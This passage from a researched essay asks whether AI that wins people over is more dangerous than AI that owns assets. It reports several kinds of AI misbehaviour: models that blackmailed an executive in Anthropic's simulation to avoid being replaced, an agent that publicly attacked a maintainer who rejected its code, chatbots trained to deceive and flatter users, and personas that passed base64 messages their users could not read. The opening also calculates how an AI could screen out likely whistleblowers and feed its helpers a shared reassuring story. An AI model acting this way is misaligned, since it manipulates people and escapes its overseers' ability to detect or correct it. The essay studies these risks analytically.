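If each of 20 people has a 5% chance of reporting and decides independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one report.

The fraud data suggest that 5% may be too high. Employees revealed 19% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. If ten employees knew about each fraud and decided independently, each had about a 2% chance of reporting it, and 20 such people would have only a 33% chance of producing at least one report. If five people knew about each bribery scheme, the 4% that whistleblowers exposed implies less than 1% per person. Nobody knows how many people actually knew. Counting undetected frauds would lower these estimates, and allowing for frauds that someone else exposed before an employee could speak would raise them. Strangers with no career at stake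 might report more readily than employees.

An AI that is good at recruiting can lower the chance of a report further by choosing its helpers. Suppose the average probability of reporting is 5%, but 10% of people would report with a probability of 45.5% and the other 90% with a probability of 0.5%. If the AI recognises and avoids everyone in the first group, the chance of at least one report from 20 helpers falls to about 10%. It could then involve about 205 people before that chance returned to 64%.

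The AI doesn't need to recognise likely reporters perfectly. It might begin by requesting harmless favours and drop anyone who asks what they are for. If this removes four out of five likely reporters, the chance of a report falls to 26%.

| Twenty helpers | Chance of at least one report |
| --- | --- |
| Chosen at random, 5% each on average, deciding independently | 64% |
| Chosen by an AI that avoids four in five likely reporters | 26% |
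| Chosen by an AI that avoids all likely reporters | 10% |
| 5% each on average, but all making the same decision | 5% |

In the last row, the 20 helpers all believe the same explanation or all follow one person's lead, so either all of them report or none does. Each still has a 5% chance of reporting, but the chance that anyone reports is also only 5%, the same as with one helper. Real groups will usually fall somewhere between this case and full independence. An AI could make its helpers' decisions less independent by putting them in touch with one another, so that each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, or by giving them all the same reassuring story in private.

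Once one intermediary talks, others may follow. In the Alstom case, one intermediary's cooperation led several others to cooperate who had previously said nothing. The first report is harder to get than later ones, and a skilled recruiter tries to prevent it.

After choosing its helpers, an AI can also make them less likely to refuse or report wrongdoing. It can give them an innocent explanation of the work, make them fond of the AI, or get them to do something slightly improper early on so that a report would incriminate them too. Chatbot users who are already devoted to their AI would need very little of this. Getting better at winning people over makes every one of an AI's helpers less likely to report it, unlike getting better at a skill such as drug design.

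Money can buy silence as well. The bribery intermediaries were paid, and nothing in the OECD's studies suggests that personal charm kept them quiet. Payments leave records that a bank might notice, but the national agencies that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions started only 2% of the bribery cases. A rich AI can also need fewer people. If it hires AI agents for 18 of the 20 jobs and fills the other two with people chosen at random, the chance of a human report is about 10%, the same as if it had screened all 20 people perfectly. Doing both would lower the chance to about 1%. A ban on ownership makes it harder for the AI to hire the 18 agents but doesn't stop it from choosing the two people carefully.

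## Chatbots that gained devoted human advocates

Some people have worked for chatbots without pay. In 2025, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT spent months posting online on behalf of characters it played for them, and other users campaigned to keep one of its models, GPT-4o, in service. An AI needs no money to recruit people who are attached to it, and the attachment can last much longer than a paid errand. The worker in Porto finished in ten minutes, but some of GPT-4o's supporters were still campaigning after 14 months.

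### What users did for the "spiral" personas

A persona is a character that a language model keeps up in conversation. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes a group of personas that claimed to be self-aware, talked constantly about spirals and recursion, and got their users to promote them. Most seem to have begun with GPT-4o. Typically, a user announced in April 2025 that their AI had "awakened", sometimes after pasting in a prompt from the internet. By May the user was introducing the persona on Reddit, and by June the two had a joint project. The chatbot gradually took over writing the user's posts, until some accounts posted almost nothing but its text.

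The projects usually took one or more of five forms:

- **Seeds** are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half of the attempts worked.
- **Spores** are files that describe one persona in enough detail for a user to restore it later, often on another company's model.
- **Forums and websites** let users share seeds and spores, and host conversations between two chatbots.
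- **Manifestos** set out the personas' beliefs at great length. Many users posted them explicitly so that future models would train on them.
- **Campaigns for AI rights** made fairly consistent demands. Lopez thinks they were mostly honest.

The personas ran on their users' ordinary accounts, so the users supplied both the computing power and the publicity. An AI that spreads this way needs no bank account, but it gets only as much computing power as a chat subscription buys.

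Some users also stopped checking what they passed on. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish to a person but that any computer can reverse. Lopez presumes that the users carrying the messages no longer knew what they said. Lopez decoded them and found commitments to non-violence and the preservation of life. The first claim of the chokepoint view, that the intermediary sees enough of what the AI is doing, failed here because the users were willing to pass messages on without checking them.

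### How Lopez found the cases

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. Lopez guesses that the true number is somewhere from about 2,000 to the tens of thousands. Lopez uses a figure of 190 million daily ChatGPT users, so 2,000 cases would be about one user in 95,000, and 20,000 would be about one in 9,500.

This kind of search finds only people who post, so it misses anyone who tried a seed and lost interest, and anyone who was just as devoted but kept it private. It therefore can't show how often people refuse when a persona asks for help. Detected bribery cases have the same limitation. Lopez names heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but these are only impressions because he did not compare these users with others.

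Lopez also judged that most of the personas were parasitic, meaning they harmed the user while getting themselves copied. A commenter objected that nothing in the post supported "most". Much of the dispute about these personas depends on whether the user or the chatbot first suggested posting. Lopez saw few full transcripts, so in most cases nobody outside the conversation knows which it was.

### Whether users or chatbots did the steering

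Several commenters argued that the users were in charge, and that a chatbot amplifies whatever they bring to it, so people who hope for a conscious AI get one. Some evidence fits this view. Lopez found a few personas that opposed the spiral talk, and these seemed to copy their users' views. Many users also pasted in a seed on purpose.

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Lopez described the texts closely but not what the users believed. Someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped and suffering has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, and "misguided altruism" may describe this better than infection. Lopez replied that the users' good motives don't make a persona harmless, and that many also acted from a sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. Both accounts describe recruiting, since a chatbot that persuades a kind person it needs help is likely to get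 it.

Steering by users does not easily explain, on its own, why so many users ended up with the same imagery. Lopez reports that people with very different interests arrived at the spiral, and that some were upset to find that others had apparently stolen their insights. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied prompts that spread from one AI agent to another. These prompts shared a vocabulary of resonance, persistence and a coming convergence, which seemed mostly unrelated to what each prompt was about. It did not take a mystically inclined user to produce this vocabulary, though models from 2026 may have learned it from the posts of 2025. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the spiral reflects the structure of a chat, in which each side's output becomes the other's input.

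Chat logs show both users and chatbots contributing to this devotion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One user asked for a ritual text that would preserve a chatbot's personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into conversation after conversation and kept improving it. The chatbot praised the user for building "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

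Across the 19 logs, chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages, and more than 80% of their messages showed signs of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Conversations tended to continue much longer after declarations of friendship or love. Moore and colleagues can't tell whether the declarations kept people talking or whether people who talked for longer were already more attached. They also chose people who had been harmed, so these rates are a poor guide to how chatbots behave with ordinary users.

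*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models how a chatbot can mislead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly. The user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot favors replies that support it, and the user becomes more confident and says so, which draws out more support. Restricting the chatbot to true statements doesn't solve the problem, because it can still choose truths that support the suspicion. Warning users that chatbots flatter people helps, but some simulated users still end up convinced of something false.

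The most likely explanation is a loop that neither side planned. Lopez also favours an unplanned process, but leaves open that some personas acted deliberately. Like the liver fluke, a seed can spread without a plan, because seeds that get people to post will reach more people. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, examines what the comparison with parasites would predict. One prediction is that later seeds should be better than earlier ones at getting users to repost them. Testing this would require dated seeds and a measure of how far each one spread, which Lopez's 115 cases don't provide.

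### How user approval can make a model agreeable

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

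Training can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody at the company wants one. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main training signal gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings give the honest reply 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.68 to 0.58. If they count for 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The two replies tie when the ratings count for 40%, and above that the flattering reply scores higher.

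The updated GPT‑4o endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company relied instead on a small user trial that had gone well. User approval therefore favoured the agreeable version both in training and in the decision to release it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

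This update probably didn't create most of GPT-4o's devoted following. The spiral personas had become common at the start of April, and Lopez suspects that an earlier update, on 27 March, was responsible. The people who protested that August had been using GPT-4o without the withdrawn update for three months. But OpenAI had already changed the model's personality several times and routinely used feedback from users, so well before April it may have been selecting for the warmth people liked. OpenAI's accounts don't isolate that effect, which would take a controlled experiment.

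A chatbot can be warm without flattering its users, and it can win them over by being useful. Some autistic users, for example, relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese history of the campaign to save GPT-4o.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025) notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that GPT-4o had been the default model for most users. OpenAI had given them almost no warning. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers complained. The model was back within days, which was the biggest concession its supporters ever won.

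| Date | What supporters wanted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | The return of GPT-4o | OpenAI restored it for paying users |
| September 2025 | An end to switching emotional conversations to another model | OpenAI called the switching a safety measure and continued |
| January–February 2026 | No retirement | OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February |
| February 2026 | Release of the model's weights for research | No release |
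| July 2026 | Release under an open licence, or at least a promise not to delete the model | No reply by October |

(A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.)

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user wrote of a persona named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public, so the percentages describe the campaigners, not GPT-4o's users in general.

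Being forced to switch seems to have turned private grievances into a political demand. About half of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" (16 of 31) also claimed a right to choose or be consulted, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Lai also points out that people who saw their companion as inseparable from one model couldn't take it to a competitor. Their only remaining option was to pressure OpenAI. Users of the spiral personas had spores they could try on another model, so they had less reason to fight any one company.

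It is hard to say how many people the final retirement affected. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be 190,000 people using Lopez's estimate of 190 million daily users, or a million if ChatGPT had a billion users. Campaigners replied that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. Their objection was reasonable, because if one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

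Far fewer people did anything about it. The main petition, which began in April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, while a petition to release the weights had 472. Just over thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices on 28 February. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid API, but OpenAI has scheduled the last two general versions there to shut down on 14 January 2027.

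### How far the advocates' influence reached

The August campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. It may also have affected later models, because OpenAI says the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and enthusiasm. A trait can outlast the model that made it popular if the company builds it into the replacement. The recruitment view is concerned with this kind of selection, but OpenAI says it carried over a friendlier style, which a model can have without deceiving anyone.

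These cases don't support the view's second claim, that a ban on ownership helps persuasive AI, because no ban caused either one. AI systems owned nothing at the time, but GPT-4o's training rewarded replies that users liked, and it would have scored those replies the same way if the law had let GPT-4o hold a bank account. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to please its subscribers. Attachment would still be worth cultivating if AI could own property, and these cases don't show whether it would be worth less.

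The evidence is mostly against the third claim, that the skill carries over to gatekeepers. OpenAI's managers decided whether GPT-4o stayed in service, and they gave way once, to paying customers. Nothing suggests that the model had charmed the managers themselves. An AI may not need to charm gatekeepers if its users will lobby for it, but in February the same managers retired GPT-4o despite users' protests.

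Supporters appealed to officials too. Xu (2026) and a co-author addressed a survey of GPT-4o users to the justice departments of California and Delaware, but there is no sign that either department intervened. By contrast, 42 state attorneys general demanded in December 2025 that chatbot developers add safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Moore and colleagues. Families of users had begun suing in August, and in November two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that alleged dependency, delusions and suicide. A devoted user is unlikely to report a chatbot, but relatives who see the damage may, and an AI that wins over one person at a time has little influence on those relatives.

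Some campaigners wanted more than access to a product. Brakel reports that part of the "Save 4o" campaign called replacing the model cruel and a violation of its rights. If such arguments ever persuaded legislators to grant AI personhood, recruiting humans would have led to AI owning assets, but the four state laws against personhood suggest this is a long way off.

Releasing GPT-4o's weights would have changed much more than keeping the model in ChatGPT for another six months. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it held the only authorised copies, and thousands of petition signatures couldn't change that. If the weights had been public, supporters could have run the model on rented servers for as long as they were willing to pay. An AI with its own money could pay for those servers, but it would also need someone to release the weights first.

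## Experiments that train models to win people over

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of training a model on users' approval, which GPT-4o's history can't do. Researchers reward a model for winning people over, then compare it with the same model before training. Most of these experiments have found more manipulation afterwards, but the amount ranges from a few extra false sales pitches per thousand to several invented facts in every conversation. There is much less evidence on whether a model trained this way would also manipulate an inspector.

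### Chatbots rewarded for a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on the approval of simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on both groups, then repeated the cycle with the new version.

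Some users were struggling with a habit such as gambling, while others wanted to book a trip, asked whether to try something risky, or raised a political question. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that and gave low ratings when the model admitted an error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. It also learned to encourage bad habits. Both behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to three times as large, changed in the same direction.

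In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only a minority of users exploitable, in the setting where people discussed their habits. These users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only they rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. A model trained with 10% exploitable users received two profiles of the same man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job. It told him to take a small dose when his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, but helped him stay clean when the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

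The model learned to identify exploitable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. When users who liked red were exploitable and users who liked blue were not, it learned to go by colour. In another variant, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. It held back with four in five of the people who would have objected, the same success rate as the AI that avoids likely reporters in the earlier calculation. These people were simulated, and a low rating is much less serious than a report to the police, but nobody had told the model to treat the two groups differently.

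Overseers could easily miss this behavior. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original. Filtering the training data had mixed results. When another model removed conversations it judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped claiming success but started talking users out of their trips.

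The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often such results occur in real products. None of the feedback came from real people, and a booking tool that never works rewards lying far more often than a normal one would.

### Training for sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning version. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, then used GPT-4o to check the messages against the source material.

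The table shows the results for text feedback. An untrained model playing against itself would win 50% of the time.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Messages with false claims, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
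| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off look clearer than it is. Its abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from training by imitating winners and the deception figure from training with text feedback. The 14% is also a relative increase, amounting to about three more false pitches among 1,024. GPT-4o's three gradings of the original Llama pitches differed from one another by more than that.

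Lying also can't explain most of Llama's gain in sales. Even if each additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, those pitches would account for only 0.3 percentage points of the 5.9-point gain. Qwen's social media posts are much better evidence of a trade-off, because false claims nearly tripled and the gradings hardly varied. But Llama won more readers while making fewer false claims. Some errors also look accidental. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78, a change that is unlikely to have won over many readers.

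El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by personal biographies. After training, 18 of 20 measures of harmful content rose with the original audience, but only 13 rose with the new one. False sales claims and populist rhetoric increased on average with both audiences, but election disinformation didn't increase on average with the new one.

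*The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) describes a related experiment that selected among rewritten political posts by how much attention a statistical model predicted they would get. It reports that this selection raised predicted attention four to six times as much as strictly factual rewriting did, and made the posts more moralising and less civil. Nobody checked the posts for accuracy, so the experiment can't confirm El and Zou's results on disinformation.

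### Political persuasion and its cost in accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of persuasion training, reports experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

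The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was fine-tuning, or further training on a specialised set of examples, here about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's minds. The other was a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one.

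For two open Llama models, the reward model added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The smaller Llama's effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on successful persuasion had no clear effect on how persuasive the models were but made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate, so this kind of training doesn't always make a model less truthful.

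The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making many factual claims. Models were most persuasive when they did this, but models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

The reward model also only selected among the chatbot's replies, much as Andy Ayrey chose among Truth Terminal's possible outputs. It never altered the chatbot itself, so it could not have changed how the chatbot behaved in other tasks. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a habit learned in persuasion carries over to other tasks.

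The 27 March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which Lopez suspects set off the spiral personas, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. It is unclear whether user feedback caused either change.

Newer models are very persuasive even without special training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. Its lead seems to come from how much it can write. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A word limit on applications to an agency might remove much of this advantage, though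 nobody has tried this with officials.

AI was also better than professional fundraisers at getting people to give money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than the control group. An AI that can't own anything needs this skill, although people may be less generous to an AI that wants the money for itself.

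The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. That drop matters in an election campaign, but it matters less with an inspector, who only has to be persuaded on the day of the decision. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the persuader had lied barely correlated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. An official with access to records and time to check them would have a better chance of noticing false claims.

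### A prosecutor trained to convince a juror

The experiment closest to persuading a gatekeeper took place in a simulated courtroom. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The prosecutor had three rounds to argue for a conviction and could use only listed evidence. Its reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's estimated probability of conviction.

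Training made the prosecutor models much more persuasive. A stubborn juror began at 10%. Before training, the smaller model brought the juror to 59% on average and the larger one to 47%. After training, both reached 96%. But invented facts also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. In the case of Francis Smith, accused of murdering Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, the prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, which wasn't in the evidence.

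The tactics most closely associated with success included false information, distortion and pressure on the juror's beliefs, but also logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics. The prosecutors made more things up when the juror was harder to convince, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on sceptical gatekeepers.

Some of the fabrications may not have been deliberate, because the models got worse during training at recognising that their own made-up claims were false. Wei and colleagues then taught them to spot fabrications almost perfectly, but this barely reduced the number of manipulative tactics they used.

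Penalising those tactics helped more. After 200 training steps, the penalised models used 55% to 57% fewer of them, but their effect on the juror grew by only about 27%. Without a penalty, it grew by roughly 75% for the smaller model and 130% for the larger one, though the starting instructions also differed. Honest examples from a stronger model improved this trade-off. A developer can therefore train a more honest persuader, but a competitor who leaves out the penalty will probably have the more persuasive product.

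Language models played every role in this courtroom, and the model that played the juror also labeled which tactics were manipulative. A human juror might have been far more suspicious of a prosecutor who kept introducing new facts.

### When bad habits spread to other tasks

Worries that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave more generally come partly from an experiment unrelated to persuasion. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

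Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, looked for the same effect in honesty. They fine-tuned small open models on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, then pressured them to contradict what they otherwise treated as true. Training on insecure code lowered Llama's honesty score on one set of questions from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics didn't lower it. In another experiment, a model trained on its own conversations with simulated users became less honest on standard tests when only 10% of those users were biased. This second experiment is the best evidence that learning to please users can lead a model to lie more generally.

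*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly in very large ones. Models usually learned the task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another replication in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned.

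The apparent purpose of the training examples also matters. When Betley and colleagues had the user request the same insecure code for teaching, most of the effect disappeared. If persuasion training works similarly, it would matter whether a model made sales by deceiving customers or by giving them good reasons to buy. But nobody knows why the effects of narrow training spread to other behavior, and the teaching version didn't completely remove the effect in every replication.

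Some of the evidence depends on details that have little to do with ethics. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. A quick fix seemed to work, but its effect mostly disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment varies a good deal from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear.

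The kind of misbehaviour also depends on the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to make harmful recommendations. Training on persuasion could produce its own pattern, such as lying to whoever the model has to convince. That would be a narrower problem than general hostility, but a worse one for gatekeepers.

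### Spread to new topics, new people and gatekeepers

When a habit learned in training reappears in a new situation, its relevance to the recruitment view depends on how that situation differs from training. A model trained to sell headphones might also lie about cameras, or it might fool human shoppers after practising on simulated ones. Neither result would show that it could get an unsafe product past a safety inspector, whose job is to question sellers' claims.

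| Spread | Tests so far | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To new topics | Williams and colleagues tested chatbots on unfamiliar problems and Wei and colleagues tested prosecutors on other kinds of persuasion | Harmful behaviour and invented facts often carried over |
| To new people | El and Zou tested a model trained on simulated shoppers with human ones | Persuasive skill carried over |
| From customers or users to gatekeepers | None | Unknown |

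There is fairly strong evidence that models trained to persuade people also deceive them on new topics. A chatbot that had learned to nudge people towards risky choices also lied about bookings, which it had never been trained on. Models trained to persuade a juror as prosecutors in Old Bailey cases invented more facts when they tried to get a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice. But the view that AI selected for recruiting humans is more dangerous depends on the opposite transfer, in which a model trained to persuade customers also deceives someone like a juror.

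The evidence from people the model wasn't trained on is about persuasive skill more than deceit. Human shoppers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly what the simulation predicted. El and Zou didn't report whether the shoppers preferred the false descriptions in particular. Real shoppers can also check claims elsewhere and leave bad reviews, which the simulated shoppers couldn't do.

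The closest test on gatekeepers involved no training. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models across 13,590 scenarios. In one task, a seller answered a buyer's questions about a product that might be defective. In another, a committee member with a hidden tie to one candidate rated all the candidates. The results suggest that manipulativeness is not a general trait. The average correlation between model rankings across the five main tasks was 0.055, close to zero, and the most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in sales.

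This is evidence against assuming that a model that is dishonest as a seller will also be dishonest as an applicant. It isn't conclusive, because six is a small number of models to rank and the scores measured different things. The debate score, for example, measured how far a model moved the jurors, while the sales score counted misleading answers. Comparing finished models also can't show how one model would change if it spent months learning to recruit people.

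Agents have pressured real gatekeepers in a few incidents, but there was no matched agent for comparison, so it is unclear whether persuasion training made the difference.

### The comparison nobody has run

The training experiments above mainly compare a model with an earlier version of itself or with models given variants of the same persuasion training. None compares a model trained to win people over with one trained equally hard to earn money. If both became less honest, intensive training for any kind of result might be the cause, in which case a ban on AI ownership would make little difference.

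Experiments that train models to sell can't show whether AI selected for recruiting humans is more dangerous than AI that owns assets, because a good seller both earns money and persuades people. AI systems that own assets will also have customers, and models told to maximise profit have lied to suppliers. El and Zou's results are therefore about as much evidence of danger from AI that owns assets as from AI that doesn't.

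A proper test would divide copies of one model into groups. Some would train as earners, with their own budget and paid work that a computer can grade, such as fixing software. Others would train as recruiters, with no budget, and would have to get simulated people to fund them or run errands for them. A third group would get the same amount of training on something unrelated. Another group of earners should also have to sell their work, since an AI earning money in the real world would have to.

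All the models would then face the same gatekeepers on matters they had never trained on. A safety inspector might decide whether to approve a building, a software maintainer whether to accept a change, and an auditor whether a company's accounts are in order. Half the requests should deserve approval and half should not, because if all of them were bad, a gatekeeper who rejected everything would look perfect. Researchers would count the bad requests the gatekeepers approved and the good ones they rejected, along with every false statement and threat.

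The test would have to measure a model's ability to manipulate people separately from its willingness to do so. In one round, the researchers would tell every model to get approval however it could. In another, they would give each model an ordinary task that happened to need someone's approval, and watch whether it manipulated anyone without being told to. A model trained to recruit people might be much better at getting approval in the first round than one trained to earn money, but no more likely to manipulate anyone in the second.

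The experiment would need a separate round in which the models trained to earn money could spend it on consultants, lobbyists or other AI agents. Without that round, the comparison would overstate the danger of the recruiters relative to the earners.

If one group got 10% of its bad requests approved and another got 15%, about 680 such requests per group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would need more if results varied a lot between copies of the same model, which is why each group needs several copies. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited thousands of people for their studies, but experienced inspectors are harder to find than survey participants. Retired inspectors could judge invented applications, so nobody would have to deceive a working official or risk approving a real building.

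## AI agents that put pressure on gatekeepers

AI agents have already put pressure on people who blocked them, first in simulations and, since February 2026, in the real world. One published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, and another invented people to vouch for malicious software. As far as anyone knows, nobody had trained either agent to recruit people, and neither was responding to a ban on owning assets. The incidents show what an agent may do to a gatekeeper when it is only trying to finish a task.

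### Blackmail in a simulated company

In the best-known simulation, published in June 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at invented companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive who was having an affair was about to replace it with a system that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

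Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to prevent its replacement, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent in an ordinary office would threaten anyone. Instructions not to harm people reduced blackmail but didn't eliminate it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 7% when it wrote that it was in a test.

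Anthropic has since reported that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards blackmails anyone in this test, but the test is famous and newer models may recognise it. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran further simulations to look for harmful conduct in models from six developers, and still described models as capable of it. It cited a real incident as a warning sign.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

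Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. Maintainers review changes that other people propose on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change meant to make some operations 36% faster. Moth's *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected* reports that Shambaugh closed the proposal within 40 minutes because matplotlib requires a human who understands the code. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* adds that the task was open only to human contributors.

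Within hours the agent had published a blog post that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and said he had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors". Willison (2026) notes that the agent also replied to the rejection on GitHub with a link to the post, so Shambaugh and the other maintainers were bound to see it.

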